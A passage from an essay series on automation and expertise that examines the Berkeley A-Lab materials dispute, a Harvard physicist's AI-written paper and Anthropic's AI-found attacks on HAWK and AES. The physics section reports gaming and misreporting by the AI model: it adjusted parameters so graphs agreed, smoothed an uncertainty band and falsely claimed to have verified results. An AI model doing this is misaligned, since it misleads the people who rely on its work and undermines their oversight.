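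The Berkeley team also said that by "novel" they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. In the revised supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same compound or a related one for 38 of 42 products. The 42 include the four inconclusive products and the two from additional work by hand. One of the earlier reports came out after the team had submitted the paper.

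The two sides still disagree about what counts as making a target. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partially disordered version, since the calculations cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this view, calling it untenable to treat the two versions as the same because order affects a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Both sides seem to agree about what the magnesium nickel oxide synthesis produced, but the Berkeley team counts the compound as a success and their critics count it as a known material. The team's published structure for it was disordered, and their supplement cites a 1992 study of the same series of mixtures.

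In other cases, the disagreement is about the powder itself. Szymanski and colleagues write that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target. Leeman and colleagues had fitted some of the A-Lab's patterns with known compounds that were not versions of the target. For instance, one product was meant to contain potassium, titanium, chromium and phosphate in a single crystal, but its pattern matched a known compound without chromium, plus separate chromium oxide. The critique by Leeman and colleagues appeared before the re-analysis and so does not address it. Better measurements, such as the composition of individual grains or diffraction with neutrons instead of X-rays, could settle many of these cases.

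### Why the errors got through

The A-Lab case is not evidence of skill decay, though Da Silva and colleagues use it to warn about scientists losing their skills. The Berkeley team could refine patterns by hand, since they later did so for every sample. They had not done this for most of the results in the original paper, which describes manual analysis only for patterns that the program had fitted poorly.

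The case fits part 1 of Bainbridge's argument, in which people are left with whatever the machine cannot handle. It also shows a weakness in relying on a poor fit to alert them. For a relative of Naples yellow that contains tin and antimony, the ordered and disordered structures produce almost identical patterns. The wrong structure would fit about as well as the right one, so nobody would be alerted. Visibly poor fits did not always help either. By the critics' count, half of the full successes had bad fits, and the team published them anyway.

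The laboratory handled mechanical faults much better. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average fault rate of about 3.9 percent. Nearly nine in ten of the faults were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. A fault paused the task until a person intervened, usually by following step-by-step instructions. These failures were obvious, as Bainbridge thought failures should be, but when the software misidentified a crystal, the laboratory kept running and used the result to choose its next experiment.

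Ceder acknowledged that people could do the refinement better, so Part 6, on machines that judge better than their supervisors, does not apply here. The difficulty was the number of samples. If a careful analysis took two hours (an invented figure), the 21 samples from one day would take 42 hours. Leeman and colleagues point out that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if it has to wait for people to analyse its samples.

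More time would not have been enough without readers able to spot the problem. The paper passed peer review nearly five months after submission, still claiming novel materials. Palgrave, who had no part in the project, saw the problem soon after publication. The referees are anonymous, so we cannot tell whether they lacked his knowledge of disorder or did not look closely at the patterns.

The A-Lab is still running and, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, is getting a furnace system that will track reactions moment by moment. Researchers currently know only what went into the furnace and what came out. If someone reads the new record, it could give them something like the working storage described in part 4.

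### A physics paper written through prompts

Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, supervised an AI model much more closely. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a calculation in theoretical physics and write the paper. He allowed himself only text prompts and did not edit the files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on answers from OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic published his account in March 2026.

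The calculation concerned the spray of debris produced when electrons and positrons collide. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray, and physicists can predict how often each value occurs. Near one value, the usual approximations break down, and Schwartz wanted to fix the prediction there. He chose the kind of problem he gives to second-year doctoral students because he was confident that he could solve it himself and check every step.

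After three days he had a 20-page draft that looked professional, with graphs in which theory and simulation agreed. Then he read it closely and found one fault after another:

| Fault | How Schwartz dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Parameters adjusted to make the graphs agree | Questioned a term that looked wrong to him |
| An uncertainty band with one source of error left out and the curve smoothed | Decided to check every step himself |
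| "Verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper | Challenged the documents |
| A result stated without a derivation | Asked for the calculation from scratch |
| A central formula copied from a different physical system | Spent hours confirming that it was wrong |

The last of these was the most serious, because every later result depended on that formula. Schwartz missed it at first too, because it looked natural. Once he was sure, he only had to tell the model in a short prompt which part was wrong and ask for a new derivation. The model then corrected the formula and redid the calculations. Finding the error was much harder than fixing it. This fits Miao Dongjing's distinction between suspecting an error and correcting one, although here it was the model that could correct the error but had not flagged it.

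The model often reported that it had verified something when it had not, and it tended to stop looking for errors after finding one. It also failed to identify which checks to run. Schwartz named the standard ones in his field, such as whether the result reduces to a known formula in a simpler limit, and each check exposed mistakes. The model took about five minutes per check. Schwartz thinks a student who did not know how to do them might have needed two weeks.

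Schwartz also had OpenAI's and Google's models check Claude's calculations. The models caught some of each other's errors, and he treated agreement among all three as a good sign. But when he went through the calculations himself, he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. He could find these common-mode errors because he knew how to do the calculation without the models.

Even with all this checking, the project took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. So the AI still saved time despite the supervision, at least for an expert working on a problem he already knew how to solve. These are his own estimates, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Nobody knows how many errors there were, so the share he caught is also unknown. He says that many cross-checks support the final graph,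 and other physicists are now using the paper and may find any remaining errors.

Schwartz's account illustrates part 3 most clearly. He describes fitting curves, running statistics and comparing results as "grunt work", and says it is one of the main ways graduate students learn. He was relieved to hand it over, but he had already learned from such work and has written a textbook on quantum field theory. A student who hands it over at the start of a doctorate might not learn to question a formula that looks natural.

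Schwartz admits that he has no great answer to what doctoral students should do now. He advises them to learn the models' strengths and weaknesses instead of dismissing the models for making things up. He suggests that those who want a scientific career consider experimental work, because someone still has to take measurements, align lasers and tighten bolts by feel inside a vacuum chamber. He thinks theoretical physics could eventually become like music theory, which people study because they enjoy it. This advice may be sensible, but it does not explain how the theorists who remain would learn to check a machine's calculations.

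He now uses language models in all his research and usually has four or five projects running at once, moving between windows to check output and send the next prompt. With his attention divided, he may find it harder to build up the detailed picture of each project that he had of the first one, a concern discussed in part 4. He still writes his own papers, because writing helps him think, and some of his own code, and this keeps him in practice. He says he is learning a great deal every day.

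### The attack on HAWK

Unlike Schwartz, the researcher who supervised the attack on HAWK did not know how to do the work being supervised, but the result still held up.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a secret key signs a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard that would remain secure against quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026.

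The scheme relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with very many dimensions. HAWK starts with a simple lattice and disguises it, and an attacker has to work out how to undo this. The cryptographers Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that this would be much easier with the right symmetry, a way of moving the lattice exactly onto itself. An attacker who knew one would need to search a lattice with only about half as many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles had no such symmetry for HAWK's lattice, so their work did not yet threaten the scheme, but Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview later found one.

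Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Several copies of the model worked on the problem and exchanged messages. One rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. He or she mainly helped with project management, such as how to track ideas.

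For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a practice target, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The estimates for the two full-size versions fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² (The Hacker News, 2026). Those attacks are still far beyond any computer, but the safety margin is much smaller than the designers intended.

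The researcher could check that the attack on HAWK-256 worked without understanding lattices. Anthropic's program computes a working secret key from a public key and signs a message with it, and NIST's reference software then accepts or rejects the signature. The Hacker News reports an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server. Like the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, this result was hard to find but easy to check, so it is another exception to part 6.

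However, the program works only for HAWK-256. The claims about the full-size versions rest on mathematics and estimates, and judging them requires expertise in the field. HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size, which determines the difficulty of the search's main step. They withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic's announcement because the straightforward repairs, such as doubling its parameters, would have made it too inefficient to compete.

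Anthropic had shared the attack with the designers in June, so they had at least four weeks to examine it. Anthropic thanked them for helping to verify the result, but The Hacker News notes that Anthropic did not say whether they had reviewed the proof, run the program or both. A few weeks is still fast compared with the two years it took to correct the A-Lab paper. The designers had a strong reason to look closely, and they could test part of the claim by running a program.

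The experts who could judge the attack were unusually well prepared, because some of them had spent years looking for one. Léo Ducas, one of the method's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent believes only one modest step was missing, and a person reached similar results later the same week.

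Part 3 puts this preparation at risk, because if AI systems find most of the attacks, fewer cryptographers will learn the subject by searching for them. Ducas has a related concern. He says that mathematics needs constant maintenance, in which people classify, compare and unify what they know, and that AI has not inherited the culture of doing this diligently. He thinks mathematicians should be careful not to lose that culture.

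Anthropic's other result from the same project was much harder to confirm. It concerned AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. The 128-bit form of AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. In about a week, Mythos Preview found a way to make the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack requires about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, all encrypted with the same key. At a trillion messages a second, collecting them would take more than a trillion years.

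Nobody can run that attack to see whether it works, so Anthropic's researchers tested its components separately and ran a complete attack only on a miniature cipher. They also consulted academics. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The team spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the method and preparing the paper.

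This check comes closest, of those in these cases, to showing what happens when supervisors have not trained in the field. The two researchers managed to check the result, though slowly, and learned some cryptography along the way. Checking a machine's work can therefore provide some of the practice that, according to part 3, automation removes, if people have a month to spend on one result. Anthropic does not say how long an expert would have needed, or whether an expert would have found anything the two researchers missed.
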